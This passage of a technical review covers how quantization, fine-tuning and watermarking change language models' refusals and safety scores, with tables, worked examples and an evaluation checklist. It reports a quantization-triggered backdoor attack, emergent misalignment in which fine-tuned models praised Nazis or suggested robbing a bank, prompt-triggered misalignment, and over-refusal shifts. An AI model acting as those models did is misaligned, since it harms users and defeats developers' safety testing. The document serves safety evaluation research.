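| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B (near-hidden) | GGUF Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

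These models refused far fewer requests overall, unlike Mistral-7B with its 4-bit cache. A team screening for falling quality would have approved nine of the ten if it tolerated a drop of 2 points, and all ten if it tolerated 5.

The three versions whose refusal rates fell the most all had higher BERTScores after compression. Rounding a model's weights shouldn't improve its output by 8 points, so a team should treat a rise like that as a warning too. A limit of 2 points in either direction would have flagged those three versions and two others. It would still have passed the remaining five, whose refusal rates fell by 12 to 23 points.

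A rise in quality alongside a collapse in refusals could also mean that something besides rounding changed. The study combined earlier GGUF evaluations with newer AWQ and GPTQ runs, and the three formats ran in different software. For instance, if one program left out the markers that show where the user's message ends, a chat model might refuse less and write in a different style. Kadadekar does not describe a control that ran the same uncompressed model in each program and compared its refusals, which would show how much of the loss came from compression.

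The format mattered much more than the nominal precision. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were hidden dangers. Two others, both made from Qwen-2.5-1.5B, lost quality and safety together, so a quality screen would have caught them. Q4_K_M, a GGUF format that also uses about 4 bits, produced no hidden dangers in six models. Its largest change in refusal, as labelled by an LLM judge, was 2.73 points, but one of the six models still failed the paper's wider safety checks. Q5_K_M and the more precise GGUF formats had no failures, but Kadadekar recommends them only as a cautious starting point for a review.

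### How far to trust the hidden-danger cases

The measured size of a refusal loss depends on how refusals are counted. The study counted them in two ways, by searching for typical phrases and by asking an LLM judge, Gemma 3 12B. For one GGUF version of Mistral-7B, the two counts differed by 65 points, several times the losses that put other Mistral versions in the table. The counts also differ for Llama-3.2-1B in the Q3_K_S format. The list of hidden dangers shows its refusal rate falling by 13.64 points, but the largest change the judge found for any model in that format was 8.18 points, below the 10-point cutoff.

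A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9%. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten cases changed category. The main result is therefore unlikely to come from one judge's quirks, but no human labelled the answers, and two language models may make the same mistakes. The judges agreed much less often on truthfulness (73.8%) than on AdvBench refusals (91.1%), so the paper's evidence on truthfulness is weaker.

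The GPTQ version of phi-2 refused far less than the baseline, which is a real change in behaviour but poor evidence that compression removes trained safety. Microsoft released phi-2 as a base model, without training it on human feedback, and Kadadekar doesn't discuss what safety training it had. Leaving this case out reduces the hidden dangers from nine to eight and doesn't affect the Llama and Mistral cases.

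The paper also has a single author and tests no model above the 7-billion-parameter class, so its results may not hold for larger ones. Xu and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B, which kept nearly all its AdvBench refusals down to a 3-bit cache but collapsed at 2 bits. The comparison is only partial because compressing the cache may do different damage from compressing the weights. To check the AWQ and GPTQ losses, having another team repeat the tests with the same software for every version would be more useful than adding a third judge.

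### Correlations that change sign

Kadadekar also asked whether better quality went with better safety as each model was compressed further. The study calculated the correlation for 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, separately for each model. For every pair, the correlation was positive in at least one model and negative in at least one other. BERTScore and ROUGE-L were each positively correlated with refusal in three models and negatively correlated with it in the other three.

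Pooling the models can hide such differences through Simpson's paradox. Suppose three versions of model A have quality scores of 40, 50 and 60 and refuse 60%, 55% and 50% of harmful requests. Three versions of model B score 70, 80 and 90 and refuse 95%, 90% and 85%. Within each model, higher quality goes with fewer refusals. But B scores higher than A on both measures, so the correlation across all six versions is positive. A team that trusted the pooled correlation would choose the version of B with a quality score of 90, which refuses the fewest harmful requests of B's three versions.

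The reversals in the study are weaker evidence than the count of 36 out of 36 makes them seem. Each correlation rests on fewer than ten versions of a model, so its sign could easily be due to chance. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six signs would agree in only one pairing out of 32, and about 35 of the 36 pairings would have mixed signs. Even if there were a real positive relationship that showed up with the right sign five times out of six, about two-thirds of the pairings would still have mixed signs. The result therefore counts against a strong relationship that holds in every model, which is what a screen needs. It doesn't establish that better quality goes with worse safety in some models, and Kadadekar puts more weight on the hidden-danger cases for this reason.

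### What earlier studies found

Researchers had doubted perplexity as a test of compressed models before these two studies. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), who are not the group that studied cache compression, evaluated four uncompressed models and 35 compressed versions of each, 144 models in all. The four were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and of Tülu-2, which is Llama-2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compressed the models mostly by pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero.

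Pruning sometimes lowered a model's toxicity scores because the model could no longer write coherent English. Removing more of Llama-2-13B's weights sharply raised its perplexity and reduced its toxicity scores, in one case almost to zero, because toxicity classifiers did not flag the gibberish it produced. Bias showed up more reliably when the model had to choose between given answers. On BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers, accuracy fell and bias rose as pruning increased.

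Quantization mostly preserved the models' overall bias and toxicity, but averaging across groups obscured changes for particular groups. Quantizing Llama-2-13B to 8 bits raised its BBQ bias score for age by 9.4 and lowered its score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2.

In a further experiment, Xu, Gupta and colleagues compared pruning a model before and after fine-tuning it to follow instructions. They used four pruning methods and two patterns of removed weights, which gave eight pairs of models. Pruning first gave the better score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, in all eight pairs, but the better score on TruthfulQA in only four. Choosing the model with the higher MT-Bench score would therefore have been no better than chance at picking the more truthful one. In one SparseGPT pair, the model that scored higher on MT-Bench (5.18 compared with 4.12)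 was truthful on only 36.5% of questions, compared with 57.5% for the other. However, the truthfulness scores come from a classifier, which may have misjudged answers from the models that produced the worst writing.

Perplexity can be the right measure of harm when the concern is how well a model handles a group's language, because it measures that fairly directly. Xu, Gupta and colleagues found that Llama-2 predicted African American English less well than standard English, and that compression didn't narrow the gap. Even with half its weights removed, the 13-billion-parameter model predicted standard English better than the full model predicted African American English. Measuring perplexity only on Wikipedia articles would not have revealed the gap.

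The 2024 study found quantization fairly harmless, but it didn't measure refusals, so it doesn't contradict the later studies. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, credit Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) with discovering that quantization can erase trained safety behaviour while perplexity stays low. They also cite work in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of sensitive information that developers had trained them to forget. Egashira and colleagues (2024) built models that behave well at full precision but become malicious once a user quantizes them, an attack that testing the original model would not reveal.

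### Compressing a model without losing its refusals

Most quantization methods try to keep each layer's output close to the original by choosing how to round the weights W and inputs X so as to minimise the reconstruction error ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖², where Q stands for rounding. This objective treats an error that affects refusals like any other error of the same size. When Xu and colleagues compared two ways of rounding Qwen-2.5-7B's cache to 4 bits, the method with the larger error preserved more refusals. KIVI, which gives each entry of the keys its own grid, had an average squared error of 0.78, and the model lost 13.8% of its refusals. With the simpler method, the error was 0.59 and the model lost 90.3%.

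Developers can therefore look for the layers where rounding does the most damage to refusals and protect those. Xu and colleagues round one layer's cache at a time, find the layer that loses the most refusals and test whether separate grids for its entries help. They summarise the answer as

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate grids) / (flip rate with one shared grid)

Per-channel reduction (PCR) measures how much giving each channel its own grid reduces the share of refusals that flip. If a shared grid flips 30% of refusals and separate grids flip 3%, PCR is 0.9, and separate grids should work well across the whole model. If PCR is low, separate grids help little, and it is better to leave the sensitive layers at 16 bits. The choice also depends on the number of sensitive layers.

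The procedure takes about 35 minutes of computing on one graphics card and needs no retraining. Keeping the first two of Qwen-2.5-7B's 28 layers at 16 bits cut its conditional flip rate at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. Using one grid for every 64 entries cut Gemma-2-9B's rate at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%, but only about halved Mistral-7B's rate, from 15.2% to 7.3%. PCR is better at predicting which remedy will help than how much it will help. DeepSeek-7B has a high PCR of 87.5%, but switching it to KIVI at 2 bits recovered only 22% of the lost refusals.

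Q-resafe (2025) instead fine-tunes a model after quantization to restore its safety, according to Wee and colleagues. They object that this requires additional curated data and works only with mixed-precision quantization of the weights alone. They are promoting a rival method, and their main comparison of results doesn't include Q-resafe, so it doesn't show which of the two works better.

Their own method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization, adds a safety term to the objective itself. It multiplies the weights by a matrix T and the inputs by its inverse, so that WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X). Before rounding, the two cancel out and the model behaves exactly as before. But T affects how the rounding errors fall, and the method searches for a T that minimises

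L = KL(fine-tuned ‖ quantized) − α · KL(pre-trained ‖ quantized)

Minimising the first term moves the quantized model's next-token probabilities towards those of the fine-tuned model, which has learned to refuse, while the second term moves them away from those of the pre-trained model, which has not. Wee and colleagues set α at 0.75. They calculate the first term on the 500 tokens that the fine-tuned model considers most probable and the second on the 500 where the fine-tuned and pre-trained models differ most. Without limiting the tokens in this way, they found that a large α made perplexity extremely high.

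A case with only two possible next words, "cannot" and "sure", shows what the second term adds. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.9 and the pre-trained model gives it 0.2. One way of rounding lowers the 0.9 to 0.8, and another raises it to 0.962. The first term is about 0.037 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Adding the second term brings the total to −0.59 at 0.8 and −1.56 at 0.962, so the method selects the rounding error that makes refusal more likely.

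An exact copy of the fine-tuned model would score −1.02 in this example, so a model even readier to refuse would get a lower loss. The search can't increase this readiness much, because T changes only the rounding errors, but the possibility is a good reason to check a model compressed this way for over-refusal.

Wee and colleagues tested the method with both weights and activations at 4 bits. They measured safety with SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safe behaviour. LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 62.6% correctly before compression, 57.5% after OSTQuant, the best existing method in the comparison, and 60.1% after the new method, which recovered about half of the loss. The gain over OSTQuant was smaller for Llama-2-7B (49.7% compared with 48.9%) and for Qwen2-7B (66.8% compared with 66.5%). The method added about four minutes to a 22-minute procedure for Llama-2-7B. Choosing a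 safe answer from a list is a different task from refusing a harmful request, so these scores don't show how many refusals the method preserves.

Perplexity predicted SafetyBench scores fairly well among methods that did not target safety. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, DuQuant, QuaRot, SpinQuant and OSTQuant, four methods that also transform the model before rounding, rank in the same order on both measures. The new method, which does target safety, has slightly higher perplexity than OSTQuant but a better safety score in all three models, so a team that chose the version with the lowest perplexity would reject the one compressed for safety.

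## Checking a model after fine-tuning

Unlike compression, fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour, so the team can use the model's score on the fine-tuning task as an extra quality metric. A 20-point gain on that task does not by itself show that the model has improved in general.

The test set for a task, such as a school science exam, rarely contains requests that a model should refuse. Fine-tuning on GSM8K could stop a model from refusing anything without lowering its accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems. The same is true of performance on a company's held-out support conversations, unless some customers asked for something dangerous.

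Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, measured task accuracy and safety side by side. They used LoRA to fine-tune four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks with checkable answers: GSM8K, ARC, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Science10k (science questions answered with reasoning). They then sent each model 1,840 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled the answers. If we take the most accurate version for each pairing of model and task, accuracy rose in all 16 pairings. The share of harmful answers rose in 11 and fell in 5. Six of them show the range:

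| Model | Task | Task accuracy, before and after | Answers labelled harmful, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | BoolQ | 42.1% → 87.3% | 9.4% → 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Science10k | 48.1% → 74.1% | 5.1% → 3.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B | GSM8K | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | ARC | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | ARC | 86.4% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 35.8% |

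Llama-3.1-8B gained more than 20 points on both GSM8K and Science10k, but its rate of harmful answers rose slightly in one case and fell slightly in the other. The two large jumps on ARC are mostly due to a measurement fault, discussed below.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

The concern that harmless training data can weaken a model's safety goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch (one pass through the data) on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received a 5.

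GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. Fine-tuning the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images, raised its rate from 0% to 18.8%. Deliberate attacks raise the rate much more. Ten openly harmful examples were enough to bring GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88.8%. But people running an ordinary fine-tune have no reason to suspect that it has made the model more harmful.

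Developers would normally choose the learning rate and batch size with only the task in mind, but higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. The damage also varied by subject, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 500 lowered it to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

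Shallow safety training and narrow safety basins are two candidate explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless tasks, such as writing recipes or summaries, can make a model less safe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether the cause was the training data or simply updating the weights. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had written itself, then fine-tuned that model on them. Its harmfulness scores were far lower than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer after one epoch than before fine-tuning, but slightly less safe by the end. So most of the loss of safety came from something in the original answers that was new to the model, either their content or their format.

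Later results are more mixed than the 2023 ones. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial data, in 216 runs. In the two models with safety training, the share of 200 harmful requests that succeeded rose by an average of only 3.3 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B on medical data. The same model's TruthfulQA score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 after medical or financial training, while Llama 3.2 1B's rose by about 0.02 after legal or financial training. Attempts to protect safety didn't reliably help, and mixing in supposedly safe conversations raised the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 9.6 points.

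Medical models show a similar pattern at larger sizes. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese conversations, compares II-Medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 for the original to 4.50 for the medical version at 8 billion parameters, and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning consistently improved safety in UltraMedical but reduced it in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. These are all finished models with different training recipes, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of medical text. They do show that a developer can specialise a model in medicine without making it less safe, although several developers have not done so.

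The largest recent figure comes from models that take audio as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers selected those recordings with a proximity filter, so the result is better evidence of how harmful harmless data can be in a bad case than of the effect of a typical dataset.

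### How much a safety score moves by itself

Most of these results compare one score before training with one score after it. Fraser and colleagues tested how much such scores vary when they repeated the same experiment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca (14,624 pairs each). They ran each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples, and saved the model after each of five epochs. Including the runs on self-written answers, this gave 150 versions. They measured harmfulness as the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled, according to the benchmark's own classifier.

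Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every combination of the two models and the two original datasets, but the size of the increase was much less consistent. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the random seed, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests.

Part of the spread comes from sampling. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at a temperature of 0 it always picks the most probable one. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same unchanged model five times at a temperature of 0.7, the score varied between runs, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user in one run and wrote xenophobic abuse in another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no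 clear effect on Mistral.

The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which are Meta's and Mistral's names for the versions without instruction training. If the experiments used those versions, the models had less safety training to lose, so the rise in harmfulness is weaker evidence about chat models, though the differences between seeds are still worrying.

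In a single before-and-after comparison, a large change is probably real, but a small difference between two fine-tuned versions may be due to chance. In the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 19.7% with 500 safety examples and 22.1% with 1,000. They report only one figure for each amount. A spread like the one on SORRY-Bench would be much larger than that difference, so the results don't establish that the extra 500 examples did harm.

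Quality metrics don't reveal this instability. Paramkusham ran each configuration with three seeds, and the loss on held-out domain text usually had a standard deviation below 0.001, equivalent to about 0.1% in perplexity. The success rate of harmful requests varied substantially more between the same runs. Two versions with nearly identical loss on the domain they were trained on can therefore differ in how often they comply with harmful requests.

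The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on another set, BeaverTails-Intent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, whereas Fraser and colleagues saw it rise or level off.

One response is to average over several tests. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for measuring and repairing safety losses, reports the mean refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests and reports over-refusal separately. The mean makes models easy to rank, but it can hide the kind of disagreement that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found. If the refusal rate falls by 21 percentage points on one set and rises by 3.5 on each of the other six, the mean doesn't change.

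Results can also go out of date when a company changes its service. Fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 Turbo more harmful in 2023, but GPT-4o-mini's harmfulness score fell when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's interface in 2025. They suspect that OpenAI added safety measures during or after fine-tuning.

### Emergent misalignment

Refusal tests use requests that a model should decline. Fine-tuning can also make a model give malicious answers to ordinary questions, which these tests may not detect.

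In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for bad behaviour that extends far beyond the narrow kind a model was trained on.

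Fine-tuning on wrong advice can cause broad misalignment, as fine-tuning on insecure code does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Every set of wrong answers had this effect, and matching sets of correct answers didn't. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for ten quick ways to make money, listed robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme first. The misalignment was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, so a loss of refusals can't fully explain it.

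Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B by training it on risky financial advice. The fine-tuned model showed no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. Fine-tuning had changed how the model answered harmless questions but had little effect on how it handled harmful ones, so a team that tested only refusals could have approved it.

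### Judging coherence first

Emergent misalignment is hard to measure because fine-tuning can also make a model write nonsense, which a judge may score as low as a malicious answer. Betley and colleagues therefore had a second model give each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

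*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) prints the full instructions to the judge, GPT-4o. When scoring coherence, the judge must ignore whether the answer is aligned or correct. A completely wrong answer can score 100, for instance if a mean person might say it. The researchers first remove answers that are mostly code, then those with a coherence score of 50 or less, then those without a numerical alignment score, which include clear refusals. The misalignment rate is the share of the remaining answers that score below 30 for alignment.

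*Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, shows how much filtering out incoherent answers can affect the measured rate of misalignment. In the experiment, a model fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic preferences gave 150 answers to each of eight questions, 1,200 in all. Of these, 918 were coherent, and 54 of the coherent answers were misaligned, a rate of 5.9%. Counting the 282 incoherent answers as misaligned too would have raised the rate to 28%.

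Even with the filter, rates from different papers aren't always comparable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) counts refusals as fully aligned instead of removing them. If a model gives 100 coherent answers, of which 40 are refusals and 6 are misaligned, its rate is 6% by this method and 10% if refusals are removed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) adds a third condition, that the answer must lie outside the subject of the training data. Otherwise a model trained on risky financial advice would count as emergently misaligned for giving risky answers about making money quickly, which is what it learned to do.

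Newer experiments suggest that misaligned models can still be coherent, so a language-quality metric could miss them. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong advice, they kept only versions that were incoherent less than 5% of the time, and still found significant misalignment in many subjects. Dubiński and colleagues found that 57.7% of the coherent answers from a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code were misaligned, as were 51.4% of those from a Qwen3-32B model trained on bad security advice. The first figure fell to 35.8% when they repeated the experiment with a slightly different set of training prompts, so the exact rates are less reliable than the finding that fluent models can be badly misaligned.

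Susceptibility varies widely, however. *Position* cites rates below 10% for Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that, within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code causes broad misalignment only in the versions specialised for coding. When Wang and colleagues used human-written text instead of synthetic answers, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

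The coherence score is useful here because it checks only whether an answer is fit to be judged. A separate judgement determines whether the answer is malicious. The inflated harmfulness scores that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found after fine-tuning on ARC show what can happen without a coherence check. ARC trains a model to answer with one letter, and the fine-tuned Qwen models often responded to harmful requests with a single letter too. A reply of "C" gives no help with a crime, but Llama Guard labelled many such replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the perplexity of the generated answers with GPT-2 and found that apparent harmfulness rose with it. They recommend always reporting this perplexity alongside safety scores, and a high value is a reason to read the answers.

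A coherence filter can also exclude too many answers. If 95% of a model's answers are coherent before fine-tuning and 40% are coherent after it, the two misalignment rates describe very different shares of its output. An evaluation report should therefore include the number of excluded answers alongside each rate.

### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Standard questions can miss emergent misalignment when the bad data was only part of the training set. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, and no more than about 2% of GPT-4.1's. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in a template as a Python string, which resembled the coding data. With this instruction, 25.0% of GPT-4o's answers and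 43.3% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. These answers were also very coherent, since the researchers had raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 99 for this test.

The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be a topic instead of a format. Researchers also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original on TruthfulQA. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

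Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code, but Dubiński and colleagues could still bring it out with code-related prompts after training such models on up to 10,000 harmless examples. Rao and colleagues found that a Qwen model's apparent resistance to bad training depended on the length of the answers in its training data. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe financial advice and then to resist further bad training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, training on risky advice could misalign the model again.

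### When perplexity rises and behaviour improves

A team can overlook a model's bad behaviour because its language-quality score is good. After preference training, a team can also make the opposite mistake and reject a better-behaved model because it has become worse at predicting web text.

The formula for the ideal aligned model, in which answers with a higher reward r(y) become more probable, shows why this can happen. Compared with the original model, the average log-probability of a set of texts changes by

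average of r(y)/β − log Z

where the constant Z keeps the probabilities adding up to 1 and equals the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the original model's own answers. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so log Z is at least the original model's average reward divided by β. If web text earns about the same reward as the original model's answers, which is plausible for a model trained to imitate it, the change can't be positive. Perplexity on that text stays the same or rises.

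Suppose that half of the web pages that pose a question then answer it, and the other half list more questions. The original model gives each continuation a probability of 0.5, so its perplexity over the two choices is 2. Answers have a reward of 1, lists have a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. After ideal preference training, the model answers 88% of the time, which is what people wanted. But half of the pages still contain lists, to which the model now gives a probability of only 0.12, so its perplexity across all the pages rises to about 3.1.

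This argument gives the direction of the change but not its size. Much web text has little to do with the choices that preference training affects, and developers can limit the change by mixing ordinary text into the training. Real training also departs from the ideal. Rao and colleagues cite work by Ren and Sutherland (2024) in which long training with direct preference optimization made even the desired answers less probable.

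A rise in perplexity may still be a sign of real damage, such as the drop in GPT-3's reading comprehension scores after OpenAI's early preference training. Testing the abilities that users need can show whether the model has been damaged. A team also cannot assume that training on preference data improved the model's behaviour. In Paramkusham's experiments, a round of direct preference optimization after domain training barely changed how often the models complied with harmful requests.

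### A before-and-after checklist

1. **Test the original model first, under the conditions of the final test.** Use the same prompts, system instructions, chat format and temperature. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate before any fine-tuning was 5.5% with the instructions used for Alpaca and 4.5% with those for Dolly.

2. **Test the version that users will get.** A result from the second epoch doesn't carry over to the fifth, and a result at a temperature of 0 doesn't carry over to a product that runs at 0.7.

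3. **Use at least two sets of harmful requests and one set of harmless requests that look harmful.** Report each result separately. Include requests from the model's new field, such as unsafe medical requests for a medical assistant.

4. **Ask ordinary open-ended questions too.** Ask some in the usual form and some that borrow the topic or format of the training data. If the team trained on code, it should request some of the answers as code.

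5. **Check that the answers are fit to judge.** Score their coherence or perplexity, count the ones excluded and read some of them. If the model now answers everything with a letter or "yes", rewrite the safety test in that format, since it is the one users will see.

6. **Repeat the right thing.** A team releasing one model should sample that model's answers several times. A team claiming that one training recipe is safer than another needs to train with several seeds. The number of prompts also limits how small a change either team can detect.

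7. **Treat a repair as another change to the model.** SafeLoRA, which adjusts the trained weights to preserve safety, cut Llama-3.1-8B's harmful answers after GSM8K training from 6.9% to 2.5% in its safest setting, but also cut accuracy from 68.5% to 49.7%. Another setting kept accuracy at 67.8% with 3.2% harmful answers. Choosing between them requires both the task test and the safety tests again.

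## Choosing among samples by perplexity or by reward

A developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, either by altering how the software picks each word, as watermarking does, or by generating several answers and keeping one. Verma, Phan and Trivedi study both in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*. They watermarked the answers of four chat models and measured the effect on safety, over-refusal and truthfulness. Then they tried to undo the damage by generating several watermarked answers to each prompt and returning only one. They tried selecting the answer with the lowest perplexity and the one scored highest by a reward model trained on preferences, so the study directly compares a quality metric with a preference-based score.

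### How the two watermarks change word choice

The first watermark, KGW, uses the last few tokens and a secret key to mark a fraction γ of the vocabulary as "green". It adds a bonus δ to the raw score of every green token, which multiplies that token's weight by e^δ before the model converts the weights to probabilities. The sample answers in Verma and colleagues' paper use γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, so each green token's weight is multiplied by about 7.4.

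Suppose a model can begin its answer to a harmful request with only two words, "cannot" with a probability of 0.9 or "sure" with a probability of 0.1. If only "sure" is green, the probability of "cannot" falls to 0.55. If only "cannot" is green, it rises to 0.985, and if both words have the same colour, it stays at 0.9. Averaged over all possible colourings, with each word green a quarter of the time, the probability of refusing falls from 0.9 to 0.85, even though the watermark has no built-in preference for either word. By the same arithmetic, a model that wrongly refuses a harmless request 10% of the time would refuse it 15% of the time. A KGW watermark could therefore make both unsafe answers and over-refusals more common.

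The second watermark, Gumbel, uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every token a pseudorandom number r between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the highest value of

log p − log(−log r)

where p is the token's original probability. If the numbers were truly random, each token would win with exactly its original probability. Researchers call such a watermark distortion-free, because nobody could tell a single watermarked answer from an ordinary one without the key.

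With a fixed key, however, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so drawing four answers would produce four copies. Verma and colleagues therefore modified the scheme. Their software treats the values as new scores and draws a token at random according to them, instead of always taking the token with the highest value. This restores variety, but the watermark is no longer distortion-free. In a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first now has a probability of about 0.816. Like KGW, the modified watermark shifts probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones.

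### Opposite shifts in different models

The four models were Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. Verma and colleagues tested safety with 3,819 prompts from existing collections, the largest being SAP200 (1,600 prompts), BeaverTails (699) and AdvBench (520). They tested over-refusal with 500 prompts from OR-Bench and 180 from XSTest, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA. GPT-4o-Mini classified each answer to the safety prompts as safe or unsafe, and scored the TruthfulQA answers from 0 to 5 by comparing them with lists of correct and incorrect answers.

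Watermarking lowered the truthfulness score of all four models, and KGW lowered it more than Gumbel did. The effect of watermarking on safety depended on the model. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, which would look like an improvement in a test of safety alone, but its rate of refusing harmless requests (over-refusal) rose by 14.2% with KGW and 43.5% with Gumbel. Qwen2-7B's over-refusal rate fell by 7.0% with KGW and 9.1% with Gumbel, while its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave more unsafe answers, and their over-refusal rates barely changed.

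Phi-3-Mini refused more harmless prompts after watermarking, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the percentages could be relative increases or percentage points. The model seems to have refused about 100 of the 680 harmless prompts before watermarking. A relative increase of 43.5% would add about 44 refusals, whereas an increase of 43.5 points would add nearly 300.

Gumbel's large effect is surprising, since a distortion-free watermark shouldn't change how often a model refuses. If the researchers used their modified version for these tests, its distortion could account for part of the shift. Using a fixed key is another possible cause. The last few tokens before an answer are often the same formatting tokens for every prompt, so the first word of every answer could receive the same pseudorandom numbers. One key might then make "I cannot" more likely across the whole test set,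 while another might make it less likely. These effects would cancel out over many keys, but not in a test with one key. Since safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, a single unlucky draw there could have a large effect. Repeating the test with several keys would show whether the shift depends on the key.

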